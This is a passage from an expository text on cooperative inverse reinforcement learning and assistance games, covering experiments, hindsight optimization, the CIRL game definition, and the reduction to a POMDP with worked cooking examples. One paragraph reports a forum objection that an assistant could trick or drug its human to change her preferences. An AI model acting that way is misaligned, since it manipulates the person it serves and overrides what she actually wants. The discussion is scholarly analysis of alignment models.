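The guarantee depends heavily on H never refusing help she could use. If she absent-mindedly walks past an open door that was on her way, the policy rules out her true goal for the rest of the episode. Fern and colleagues used a different method in their experiments, one that allows for such slips.

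### Experiments with people and folders

In the experiments, R begins by assuming that H is noisily rational, in the Boltzmann form, and adjusts this model as it watches her. It scores each of its own actions by averaging over goals:

score(a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s, a)

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if the goal is g and R knows it from then on. Fern and colleagues tested two ways of estimating Q_g. One solves the MDP for each goal in advance, assuming R will keep helping. The other, called rollout, simulates what happens if R helps once and H then finishes the task alone.

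Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In the doorman game, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect something such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, and the player must open a door before walking through it. The assistant can open one door before each of the player's moves, and the door closes after one step. In the kitchen game, the player prepares one of eight recipes with ingredients from two shelves. The assistant can open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, and it may take several actions in a row. It cannot pour, because pouring is irreversible. The kitchen game is not a helper-action MDP, since the player can't ignore what the assistant has done.

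| Game and method | Actions needed without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, solved in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, solved in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The figures without help are calculated for a player who makes no mistakes. Real players would probably have needed more actions on their own, so the savings may be understated. In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The remaining 22% was for opening the first door, which the player always had to do herself. Some players stuck to one route whatever the assistant did, while others went through whichever useful door was open.

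In the kitchen, the version solved in advance tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe, while the rollout version helped sooner. This is probably because they estimate Q_g differently. The first assumes R will know the goal at the next step, so it expects to lose little by waiting, whereas rollout assumes R can help only with its present action.

Fern and colleagues also checked how much R loses by not planning further ahead. With simulated players in the doorman game, a search three steps deep raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, searching ahead made no significant difference. Both games suit a myopic assistant because players reveal their goals by pursuing them. R also could not ask questions in either game.

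The third test used records of real computer use. An existing program, the folder predictor, suggested three folders whenever a user opened or saved a file. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 such requests, in a hierarchy of 226 folders, with a simulated user who accepted any suggestion that shortened her path. She needed an average of 1.37 clicks per request with the existing program, compared with 2.6 with the Windows default. Revising the suggestions after each click reduced the average to 1.34, and considering all folders, instead of only those used before and the folders above them, reduced it to 1.32. Both changes together reduced it to 1.23, about 10% below the existing program. No person used the improved version, and the simulated user cooperated exactly as the model assumes.

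Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, purpose-built programs could handle all three tasks. The case for their framework is that the same method worked for all three.

### Hindsight optimization

The averaging formula also appears in robotics. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) studies a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks while the robot adds its own movements. The robot is not told which object the person wants to grasp. The usual approach was to predict one object and help only as far as confidence in that prediction allowed. The paper instead treats the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP and chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all goals. If three objects stand at the far end of a table, moving the hand forward helps with all of them, so the robot can start helping before there is any evidence of which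 one the person wants.

Positions and movements are continuous, which makes the exact POMDP intractable. Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, replaces it with an easier problem in which the robot will learn the goal at the next step. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, explain this as exchanging the order of two operations. Let V(x, g; ρ) be the expected cost of following robot policy ρ from position x when the goal is g. Then

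Σ_g b(g) minᵨ V(x, g; ρ) ≤ minᵨ Σ_g b(g) V(x, g; ρ)

The right side is the true problem, in which one policy has to serve for every goal until the evidence shows which goal is the right one. The left side is the approximation, which picks the best policy for each goal separately and averages the costs, so it never overestimates the true cost.

An assistant that expects to learn what H wants at the next step anyway has no reason to gather information. The assistant in the earlier example is 0.88 sure that H wants coffee, and asking her reduces its reward by 0.05. Suppose it can also wait, which reduces its reward by 0.01 per step, and that H is reading and does nothing informative. Asking is still best. But if the assistant expects to learn the answer at the next step, it calculates a value of 0.99 for waiting, 0.95 for asking and 0.88 for bringing coffee, so it waits. Its belief does not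 change, so it makes the same calculation at each step and keeps waiting for as long as H reads.

Javdani and colleagues argue that this rarely matters when a person is steering, because her joystick movements keep supplying evidence. They add that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as an oracle to be questioned. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares averaging over goals with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best policy for that goal. When the quickest route to the likeliest goal would put another likely goal out of reach, averaging keeps both reachable. However, in a problem where the inferred goals were wrong, averaging failed, while the random choice sometimes helped by chance.

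In 2015, Javdani and colleagues tested the robot arm with ten people who had experience in robotics. Each participant picked up a canteen, a block and a cup using both hindsight optimization and the older predict-and-blend method. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and used the joysticks significantly less. Yet they tended to prefer predict-and-blend, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for predict-and-blend) to 7 (strong preference for hindsight optimization). This tendency was not statistically significant in such a small group. Several participants disliked having less control over the arm.

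The 2017 paper adds a harder task, in which users steered a fork to a bite of food. In this task, the predict-first method helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence it needed to start. Users finished faster with the hindsight method, and this time they preferred it. In a gift-wrapping task shared between a person and a robot, the hindsight method reduced idling and collisions, but the results for total time were mixed.

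### A fixed policy or a second player

Both models assume that H takes no account of what R believes. Fern and colleagues describe H as oblivious to R's presence and beliefs. She may walk through a door that R has opened, but she never acts to inform R. Javdani and colleagues assume that H steers as if R gave no help.

Participants in the study by Javdani and colleagues adapted to the robot's help, which the model did not account for. Some let the robot move mostly on its own and used the joysticks only to correct its course. One never steered along one axis in three trials with the new system, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects in that direction. Javdani and colleagues suggested extending the model to a stochastic game, in which the user could adapt to the help she receives.

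The 2016 game makes that kind of change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their model, with θ encoding the goal, and name the treatment of the human as the key difference. In formal terms, the hidden-goal MDP includes H's policy π among its given parts, and the game does not. Let V(π, ρ) now stand for the expected reward when H follows π and R follows ρ. The two models then pose different problems:

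- Hidden-goal MDP: find the ρ that maximizes V(π, ρ), for the given π.
- Game: find the π and ρ that together maximize V(π, ρ).

In the same environment, the best value in the game is at least as high as in the hidden-goal MDP, because H could always choose the given π. It is higher when H can gain by teaching R. Suppose H is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and fills the kettle first in either case. R then fetches one of two tins, which saves her 4 steps if it is the right one and none otherwise. R can't infer which drink she wants from seeing her fill the kettle, so it can only guess, for an expected saving of 2 steps. If H spent one extra step tapping the tin she wants, R would always fetch the right one, and the net saving would be 3 steps.

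With π fixed at filling the kettle, no policy for R can save more than 2 steps on average. Since π can be any policy, a designer could write tapping the tin into it by hand, and R would then make good use of the tap. But the designer would have to think of it first. In the game, tapping the tin is an action H can choose, and the shared reward gives her a reason to choose it.

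## The definition of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. A Markov game extends an MDP to several players, so the next state and the payoffs depend on the present state and on what every player does. The game has these parts:

- S, a set of world states;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the sets of actions open to H and to R;
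- T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′), the probability that the two actions lead from state s to state s′;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters;
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive for those actions in state s when the parameter is θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a joint prior distribution over the starting state and θ;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

θ can be anything that settles what H wants, such as a list of weights or the name of a dish. R knows the function r but not the θ to put into it.

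Because P₀ is a joint distribution, the starting state can be evidence about θ. Suppose H is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich, and a tomato is already on the counter on 80% of her soup days and 20% of her sandwich days. If R sees a tomato there, it assigns probability 0.8 to soup before either player acts. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the starting state and θ separate distributions, so the starting state can't be evidence about θ. That version also excludes γ = 1, since the total reward of an endless game without discounting could be infinite.

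### The order of play

The game proceeds as follows:

1. Chance draws the starting state s₀ and the parameter θ from P₀.
2. H observes θ, and R does not.
3. Both players observe the current state sₜ.
4. H chooses an action aᴴₜ and R chooses an action aᴿₜ, at the same time.
5. Both players receive the reward r(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ), and each observes the other's action.
6. Chance draws the next state from T, and play returns to step 3.

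The first two steps happen only once. Since the players act simultaneously, R can't respond to H's action until the next round. If the game lasts one round and R must bring either coffee or tea, R can only guess, and earns 0.5 on average. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses the same parts but lets H move first in every round. R could then see H point at the coffee before choosing, and earn 1. The original definition can reproduce this order of play by splitting each round in two. The state records whose turn it is, and T and r ignore the other player's action.

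### Policies and the value of a pair

Let hₜ be the history up to round t, meaning all the states so far, including the current one, and both players' past actions. A policy for each player is a function that picks an action:

aᴴₜ = πᴴ(hₜ, θ) and aᴿₜ = πᴿ(hₜ)

The two policies take the same inputs, except that H's also takes θ. In the hidden-goal MDP, H's policy depended only on the current state and her goal. Here it can also depend on the history, so H can repeat a hint that R has missed, or stop hinting once R has understood.

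The value of a policy pair is the discounted reward it earns on average:

V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The average is over the draw of s₀ and θ and any randomness in T. If H is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich, and the two take equally long, a policy pair that works perfectly for soup and always fails for a sandwich is therefore worth half as much as a pair that works perfectly for both. An optimal policy pair has the highest value that H and R could achieve if they agreed on both policies before H learned θ.

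### The cooking game

The soup-and-sandwich example of Malik and colleagues fits the definition like this:

| Part | In the cooking game |
|---|---|
| S | The number of units of bread, meat and tomato prepared so far |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing |
| T | Adds what the players prepare to the totals, with certainty |
| Θ | Sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomato) |
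| r | 1 for completing the dish that H wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | Nothing prepared yet, and a probability of 1/2 for each dish |

Suppose the game lasts two rounds, the fewest in which two players can make soup, and set γ to 1. In the solution that Malik and colleagues describe, R starts with meat, which both dishes need. Meanwhile, H prepares a tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here R can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. In the second round, they add bread and a tomato for soup, or two units of bread for a sandwich. The value of this pair of policies is 1.

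Other pairs do equally well, and R doesn't need H's signal in this small game. R can prepare meat and then bread whatever H does, because both dishes need at least one of each. H supplies the rest, which is two tomatoes for soup or one unit of bread for a sandwich.

Even with only two rounds and two dishes, finding a good pair of plans by listing them all would be slow. A plan for R consists of a first action, plus a second action for each of the four things H might do first, so R has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans. H needs a plan of the same kind for each dish, so she has 1,024², or about a million, combinations. Combining these with R's plans gives more than a billion pairs.

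### What each assumption does

Because the payoffs are identical, neither player gains when H hides what she wants or R ignores it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a version of the assistance game as a signalling game, in which an informed sender makes a move and a receiver responds. Unlike in other signalling games, the receiver tries to maximize the sender's utility. If R earned a commission of 2 for every coffee, on top of H's reward of 1 for the right drink, it would bring coffee whatever she did, and even clear signals from her would be useless.

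The parameter θ is static, so R can accumulate evidence about it from everything H does. If chance drew a new θ in every round, H's actions on Monday would give R no evidence about what she wants on Tuesday, although they could still help R learn how she signals. H can still want different drinks at different times under a static θ, because the state can include the time of day. A single θ can then assign a high reward to coffee in the morning and to tea in the afternoon.

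In the CIRL game, R can't change what H wants. The forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* objects that real machines might. In its example, R's first move could be to trick or drug H, after which she pursues a different preference. In general, no single θ accounts for her behaviour both with and without the drug. If R takes her later behaviour as evidence of what she wants, it is in practice choosing her preference for her, and it will favour whichever is easier to satisfy. A reply to the post suggests that the model may be unable to represent such an action. Both players see the whole state, so the state can't include H's private thoughts, and R can't tamper with them.

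H also knows θ exactly, so information about θ flows only from her to R. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) drops this assumption in a game where neither player knows the reward function and only the human observes the rewards. The forum post denies that people know their own values, and it also criticises CIRL for assuming that H is rational. The second criticism applies to the solution more than to the definition, which allows any function πᴴ, rational or not. H's rationality is assumed only when looking for the best pair of policies.

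The prior is common knowledge in the model, so H can predict how R will interpret her actions. Lazarski and Fisac note that, for any given policy of H's, either player can calculate R's belief from the prior and the history. Suppose H wants tea and gives a hint that is four times as likely from someone who wants tea as from someone who wants coffee. If R starts with a belief of 0.5 in tea, the hint raises it to 0.8 and R brings tea. If R starts at 0.1, the same hint raises it only to 0.31 and R brings coffee. Because H knows the prior, she can predict in the second case that one hint won't be enough.

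The prior must also give some probability to the true θ, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If H wants an omelette and Θ contains only soup and sandwiches, R will keep choosing between soup and sandwiches. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation analyses a related problem in which a robot takes orders from a person but its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about. The robot then has some chance of acting wrongly at every step, indefinitely.

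Both players see the whole state, so θ is the only thing that one of them knows and the other doesn't. If a cupboard blocked H's view of the counter, she would have to guess which ingredients R had seen. Later versions of the game allow this kind of partial observability.

Finally, each player sees the other's actions. In the cooking game this adds no information, because R knows what it has prepared and can work out H's contribution from the totals. It matters when an action doesn't change the state. If H taps the tin she wants, the tin stays where it was, and the tap helps only because R sees it. H also needs to see R's actions if her policy is to respond to them.

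### Rewards that the assistant does not observe

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that both players receive the reward in every round, but R's policy takes only the history of states and actions as input. The reward counts towards R's payoff, which determines how good its policy is, but gives R no information. R can still calculate its expected reward by averaging r over its belief about θ.

The problem would be very different if R could see the rewards, because R knows the function r and could rule out every θ that would have given a different reward. Suppose H is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, gives no hints, and receives one drink from R on each of ten mornings, with a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. An assistant that can't see the rewards earns an average total of 5. One that can see them guesses on the first morning and knows the answer from then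 on, so it averages 9.5. This second assistant learns by trial and error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and H has little reason to teach it.

Visible rewards would not help in the two-round cooking game, where the only reward above 0 arrives when the dish is finished. They are also less informative if θ changes. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sees the reward after each round, but H may want something different in the next. The rewards help the assistant learn how to respond to H's actions, but H still has to signal what she wants each round.

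### Teaching and learning as incentives

The reward function depends on the state, the actions and θ, but not on R's belief, so neither player receives reward directly when R learns. H teaches because a better-informed R will choose better actions later, and R learns for the same reason. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the model's name to this incentive for H to behave informatively.

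The two-dish game is too easy to show the incentive at work. Suppose H might also want a tomato salad (one unit of bread and three of tomato), with each of the three dishes equally likely and still only two rounds. All the dishes need bread, so R starts with that. The value then depends on what H does in the first round and whether R pays attention:

- If R ignores H, its best second action is either meat, which suits the sandwich and the soup, or tomato, which suits the soup and the salad. One dish always fails, and the value is 2/3.
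- If R pays attention, and H chooses at random between the ingredients her dish still needs, R can respond correctly to bread or tomato. But meat could mean a sandwich, which now needs one more unit of bread, or soup, which needs two tomatoes. No second action by R suits both. H prepares meat a third of the time and R is wrong in half of those cases, so the value is 5/6.
- If H always prepares bread first when she wants a sandwich, meat can only mean soup. R then always chooses correctly, and the value is 1.

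Bread and meat contribute equally to a sandwich. H's only reason to choose bread first is what R will infer from it.

H also has no reason to teach R more than it can use. When she prepares a tomato, R can't tell whether she wants soup or salad, but it should prepare another tomato next in either case. Research on optimal teaching instead treats efficient learning as the objective. A teacher who wanted to make R as certain as possible would start with meat whenever she wanted soup, to distinguish it from salad. In this CIRL game, the extra information wouldn't increase the reward, and H wouldn't start with meat if that slowed the cooking.

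The formal model gives the human an incentive to teach, whether or not real people respond to that incentive. In a pilot study they call very preliminary, Malik and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that people do teach when they work with a robot.

### The contrast with principal–agent problems

The 2016 definition also calls H the principal and R the agent, terms from economics. In a principal–agent problem, a principal such as an employer sets incentives so that an agent such as an employee will act in the principal's interest. This is difficult because employees have desires of their own. The 2021 dissertation cites the example of a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. Repairs are easier to count than honest diagnoses, but paying for them gives mechanics a reason to tell customers that their cars need work when they don't.

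The mechanics already know what the owner wants, so explaining it to them would not solve this problem. R, however, has no competing desire and lacks only that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely from this lack of information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. The principal in a CIRL game also holds the private information, whereas a mechanic knows more than the owner about the state of the car. Economists therefore study which payments would make an agent behave well, while CIRL researchers study how the principal can best convey what she wants.

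The two problems still have much in common. Hadfield-Menell compares a reward function to a contract, which specifies what an agent receives in each situation and usually leaves some situations out. Several of the economists' explanations for these gaps also apply to machines. People fail to foresee every case, and working out and writing down all the terms takes a lot of effort. Other explanations are strategic. For example, one party may keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal something the other could exploit. Hadfield-Menell considers these less relevant to one person and one machine, because an artificial agent's preferences are much closer to a blank slate. The strategic explanations would become relevant again in a game with two people who want different things, such as a designer and a user.

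When a contract doesn't cover a situation, an employee can often fill the gap with common sense, and courts and social norms help settle what the contract implies. A machine that optimizes a written reward function doesn't fill gaps in that function this way unless its designers have provided for it.

The comparison with a blank slate assumes that designers can give a machine any objective they choose. The definition makes the same assumption when it sets R's payoff equal to H's reward, and it does not specify how to build a machine with that objective. If training left a machine with goals of its own, its designers would face a problem closer to the garage owner's, and telling the machine what they wanted would not be enough.

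## Reducing the two-player game to a single-agent problem

The two-dish cooking game lasts only two rounds but has more than a billion pairs of plans. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP, and no efficient algorithm can solve Dec-POMDPs in general. But a CIRL game is unusually simple because only H has private information, and she receives all of it at the start. From then on, both players see every state and action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this structure to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, to which standard planning methods apply.

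### An imaginary coordinator

The technique comes from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which studied teams whose members have some information in common. It helps even in one-round problems. Suppose two friends are going out together and one umbrella is enough for both. They both hear a forecast of rain or sun. Each then looks out of a different window, sees clouds or clear sky, and decides whether to bring an umbrella. A strategy specifies a choice for each of four cases (two forecasts times two views), so each friend has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 16² = 256 pairs of strategies.

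Suppose a coordinator hears the forecast but can't see out of either window. The coordinator gives each friend a decision rule, such as "bring an umbrella if you see clouds". Each friend has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each forecast. The coordinator can find the best pair for rain and the best pair for sun separately, which means comparing only 32 pairs. This still finds the best overall strategy, because a strategy for all four combinations of forecast and view consists of one rule for rain and another for sun.

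The coordinator doesn't have to exist. Mahajan and Mannan point out that it uses only information that every member has, so each member can do its calculations alone. If the friends have worked out the rules in advance, they both know which pair applies as soon as they hear the forecast, without having to communicate.

When a problem lasts many rounds, the coordinator chooses new rules in each round and learns from whatever becomes common information. Nayyar and colleagues show that its task is a POMDP in which the members' private information is part of the hidden state. This requires that the members never forget common information, because otherwise the coordinator could not update its belief from one round to the next.

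### The coordinator in a CIRL game

In a CIRL game, the common information is the history of states and actions, and H's private information is θ. The coordinator therefore gives H a decision rule δ, which assigns a human action to every possible θ. R has no private information, so the coordinator gives it an action aᴿ directly.

Let b be the coordinator's belief about θ. Each round goes as follows:

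1. The coordinator sees the state s and chooses a pair (δ, aᴿ).
2. H takes the action δ(θ), and R takes aᴿ.
3. The coordinator sees H's action aᴴ and rules out every θ for which δ prescribed something else. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Chance draws the next state.

In symbols, the new belief is

b′(θ) = b(θ) / Σₖ b(k) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over every k with δ(k) = aᴴ. The next state adds no evidence about θ, because its probabilities depend only on the old state and the two actions, which the coordinator already knows.

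In the three-dish version of the cooking game, H wants a sandwich (two bread, one meat), soup (one bread, one meat, two tomato) or salad (one bread, three tomato). The coordinator starts with a belief of 1/3 in each. It tells R to prepare bread and gives H the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomato for soup or salad". If H prepares bread, the belief in a sandwich rises to 1, and the players only need to add meat to complete it. If she prepares a tomato, the belief becomes 1/2 for soup and 1/2 for salad. The coordinator then tells R to prepare another tomato and gives H the rule "meat for soup, tomato for salad", which completes whichever of the two she wants.

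The coordinator's best achievable value satisfies an equation much like the one for an MDP:

V(s, b) = max Σ_θ b(θ) [ r(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, δ(θ), aᴿ, s′) V(s′, b′) ]

The maximum is over all pairs (δ, aᴿ). Teaching has value in this equation only through b′.

### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the reduction as Theorem 1. For every CIRL game there is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a θ. For every policy pair in the game, the POMDP has a policy that earns the same total reward.

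The proof starts from H's policy πᴴ(h, θ), which takes a history h and a θ. Fixing h leaves a function of θ alone, which is a decision rule. A coordinator can therefore imitate any policy pair by choosing δ(θ) = πᴴ(h, θ) and aᴿ = πᴿ(h) after each history h. If the random draws are the same in both problems, then by induction the states and actions match at every step, and so do the rewards.

This only goes from the game to the POMDP. Solving the game through the POMDP also requires the reverse, since otherwise the coordinator might achieve something that no pair of players could. Nayyar and colleagues prove both directions for their general model, which includes CIRL games with finite sets of states, actions and parameters. To convert a coordinator's policy into a pair of player policies, each player calculates what the coordinator would choose and carries out their own part.

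A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the proof of Theorem 1 either wrong or not clear enough. The reviewer objected to the statement that R can simulate the coordinator, whose actions include a decision rule for H. But R can calculate that rule without knowing θ, because the rule lists an action for every θ. R would need θ only to know which of these actions H will take, and R can choose its own action without knowing that.

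Corollary 1 concerns how much the players have to remember. There is an optimal policy pair in which R's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and H's action depends only on those two things and θ:

aᴿ = πᴿ(s, b) and aᴴ = πᴴ(s, b, θ)

This follows because the belief in a POMDP is a sufficient statistic. The coordinator can choose (δ, aᴿ) from s and b alone, and its belief is the same as R's because R has no information beyond what both players share. H can also calculate b, since she sees everything R sees. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the state must also include the number of rounds left.

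The corollary guarantees only that some optimal pair has this form. If H follows a different kind of policy, R's belief may not be enough for it to choose the best action. Suppose H will tap the tin she wants in the third round, but only if R greeted her in the first. In the second round, the tins' positions and R's belief of 1/2 are the same whether or not R greeted her. But R should wait for the tap if it greeted her, and may as well guess immediately if it didn't. Both players have to adopt the simpler form together, which is why, as Nayyar and colleagues note, one can't obtain their result by fixing one member's strategy and improving the other's.

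### How large the saving is

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the reduction exponentially decreases complexity compared with a general Dec-POMDP. In the general case, the coordinator's hidden state must include everything each agent has privately observed. A decision rule needs an entry for each of an agent's possible private histories, and these multiply with every round. In a CIRL game, H's private information never grows, so neither the hidden state nor the number of rules increases during the game.

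The saving is large in the two-round game with two dishes. The coordinator has 4² = 16 possible rules for H and four actions for R, or 64 pairs. After the first round, it can be in at most 112 situations, because each pair leads to two possible human actions if the rule assigns a different action to each dish and one if it doesn't. The coordinator compares 64 pairs in the first round and 64 in each of these situations, for a total of at most 7,232 comparisons instead of a billion.

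However, the coordinator's action set grows very quickly with the number of things H might want. It has

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

members, since a rule chooses one of |Aᴴ| actions for each of |Θ| parameters. With four actions for each player, the numbers are:

| Recipes | Decision rules for H | Coordinator's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

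Going from two recipes to ten makes the hidden state space five times as large and the action set 65,536 times as large. The reduction does give an exponential saving compared with teams whose private information keeps growing, but the size of the reduced problem still grows exponentially with |Θ|. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem has a much larger action space and may still be very challenging. According to Malik and colleagues, the reduction on its own is practical only for very small games, because the running time of exact POMDP algorithms grows exponentially with the number of actions.

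### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues avoid listing the decision rules by planning for R alone and calculating what H would do in response.

A plan σ for R consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a function v, which assigns a further plan to each action H might take. Let α(s, θ; σ) be the expected reward from state s if H wants θ and R follows σ. If H takes action aᴴ now, what she can expect from the next round onwards is

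Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ) = Σₛ′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α(s′, θ; v(aᴴ))

H knows s and θ, so she can calculate this for each of her actions and choose the best. The modified Bellman update builds her choice into the value of the plan:

α(s, θ; σ) = r(s; θ) + γ max Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ)

The maximum is over H's actions. The reward is outside the maximum because it depends only on the state and θ. If it also depended on the actions, it would go inside. The planner works backwards from the last round, building longer plans out of shorter ones, then chooses the plan with the highest average value, Σ_θ b(θ) α(s, θ; σ).

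Malik and colleagues let R's plan branch only on H's action. That is enough in the cooking game, where the players' actions determine the next state. If chance also affected the next state, the plan would have to branch on that state as well.

Consider this plan for R in the three-dish game. R prepares bread first. It then prepares meat if H prepared bread, a tomato if she prepared meat or a tomato, and nothing if she did nothing. The table gives the value of each first action for H, assuming she makes the best choice in the second round:

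| H wants | Bread first | Meat first | Tomato first | Nothing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best entry in each row gives H's decision rule: bread for a sandwich, meat or tomato for soup, and tomato for salad. The planner has calculated 12 numbers instead of comparing 64 rules. With ten recipes, it would calculate 40 numbers instead of comparing 1,048,576 rules.

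The coordinator can't choose each entry in a decision rule separately, because the entries affect one another. The value of preparing meat when H wants soup depends on what R believes after seeing the meat, which depends on whether she would also prepare meat when she wants a sandwich. Once R's response to every human action is fixed, H only needs to know what R will do, not what it believes. The planner can then choose the best action for each θ separately, and these actions together form the best rule. The planner still accounts for R's uncertainty about θ, because R's plan has to be the same for every θ.

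Malik and colleagues prove that the method produces an optimal policy, because the maximum never discards H's best action. They also prove that the update reduces the time and memory for one step of exact planning by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, because the planner searches |Aᴿ| actions instead of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|.

In tests with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and it ran out of memory with four. The modified method took 0.07 seconds for two recipes, 0.11 seconds for three, and 0.31 seconds for six.

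The number of R's own plans still grows rapidly with the number of rounds. If each player has four actions, R has 4 plans for one round, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 for two, and 4 × 1,024⁴, or about 4.4 trillion, for three, before the planner discards the inferior ones. The number of actions is therefore a more serious obstacle than the number of recipes. In the tests, adding a third ingredient raised the modified method's time to five seconds, while the standard method did not finish within two hours. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same update into approximate algorithms, which handled one game with about 10¹⁰ states.

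### A human who chooses noisily

The coordinator assumes that H follows her rule perfectly. If she takes an action that the rule doesn't prescribe for any θ, such as doing nothing in the first round of the three-dish game, the belief update divides by zero.

The modified update can allow for mistakes. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over what H might do:

α(s, θ; σ) = r(s; θ) + γ Σ π(aᴴ | Q) Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ)

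The sum is over H's actions, and π(aᴴ | Q) is the probability that she takes action aᴴ, given the Q-values of all her actions. Boltzmann rationality is one example, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Unlike in a hidden-goal MDP, where the human policy is fixed, H can respond to R's plan in this model. She still tends to choose actions that R will interpret correctly, but she sometimes makes mistakes.

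Allowing for H's mistakes can change which plan is best. Suppose β is 2 and H makes mistakes only in the first round. If she wants a sandwich, she prepares bread first with probability e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. The probability of a correct first action is the same for salad, but 88% for soup, because two of her actions work. R's plan therefore succeeds 77% of the time on average. But R wastes its second turn when H does nothing. If it prepared meat instead, H could still add bread and complete a sandwich. This raises the success rate for a sandwich to 88% and the average to 82%. With a perfectly rational H, the change would make no difference, because the original plan already succeeds every time.

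In a simulation with three ingredients and four recipes, H and R prepared the right dish more than 90% of the time when H followed the CIRL solution, even if she followed it noisily. That average includes cases where R was trained with the wrong model of how rational H was.

The proof of optimality doesn't carry over to the noisy version, because it relies on H always choosing the action with the highest value. When H is noisy, a better response to one of her mistakes can lower the value of R's plan, because she becomes more likely to make that mistake. In the original plan, doing nothing is worth 0 to an H who wants a sandwich. If it were worth 0.2, she would do it more often, and the plan's value when she wants a sandwich would fall from 0.711 to 0.707. Exact planning normally discards a plan when another is at least as good in every state, but with a noisy human, the discarded plan might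 have been part of the best one.

### A plan agreed before θ is drawn

Both methods search for H's and R's policies in advance and assume that the players can adopt them before H learns θ. The timing matters because H's actions work as a code for θ. If H chose the code after learning θ, R would have to guess both the code and θ.

Designers can program R to follow its part of an optimal policy pair, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to make both players follow a set policy. They suggest, however, that the solutions may help in training people to be better teachers. They also distinguish finding an optimal policy pair from solving the game in practice, where an assistant must act without knowing which strategy the person is using.

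The modified update weakens the assumption only slightly. H no longer needs a decision rule from a coordinator, but she has to know how R will respond to each of her actions, since her Q-values depend on it. If she wanted a sandwich and didn't know R's plan, she might well start with meat, which would be sensible if she were cooking alone, and R would then add a tomato.

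## The assistant's best response to a fixed human policy

The coordinator chooses H's decision rule as well as R's action. An assistant that works with a real person cannot choose her decision rule, but it can choose a best response to her policy πᴴ. This is a policy πᴿ that maximizes V(πᴴ, πᴿ) while πᴴ stays fixed. Finding one is a problem for a single decision-maker, because a person whose policy never changes is part of R's environment.

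### The assistant's POMDP

Suppose H takes action aᴴ in state s with probability π(aᴴ | s, θ). R then faces a POMDP with these parts:

- the state is the pair (s, θ), of which R sees only s;
- the actions are R's own, Aᴿ;
- the observation in each round is H's action and the next world state;
- the reward is r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which R does not observe.

Malik and colleagues write the dynamics as a product:

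P(s′, aᴴ | s, aᴿ, θ) = π(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′)

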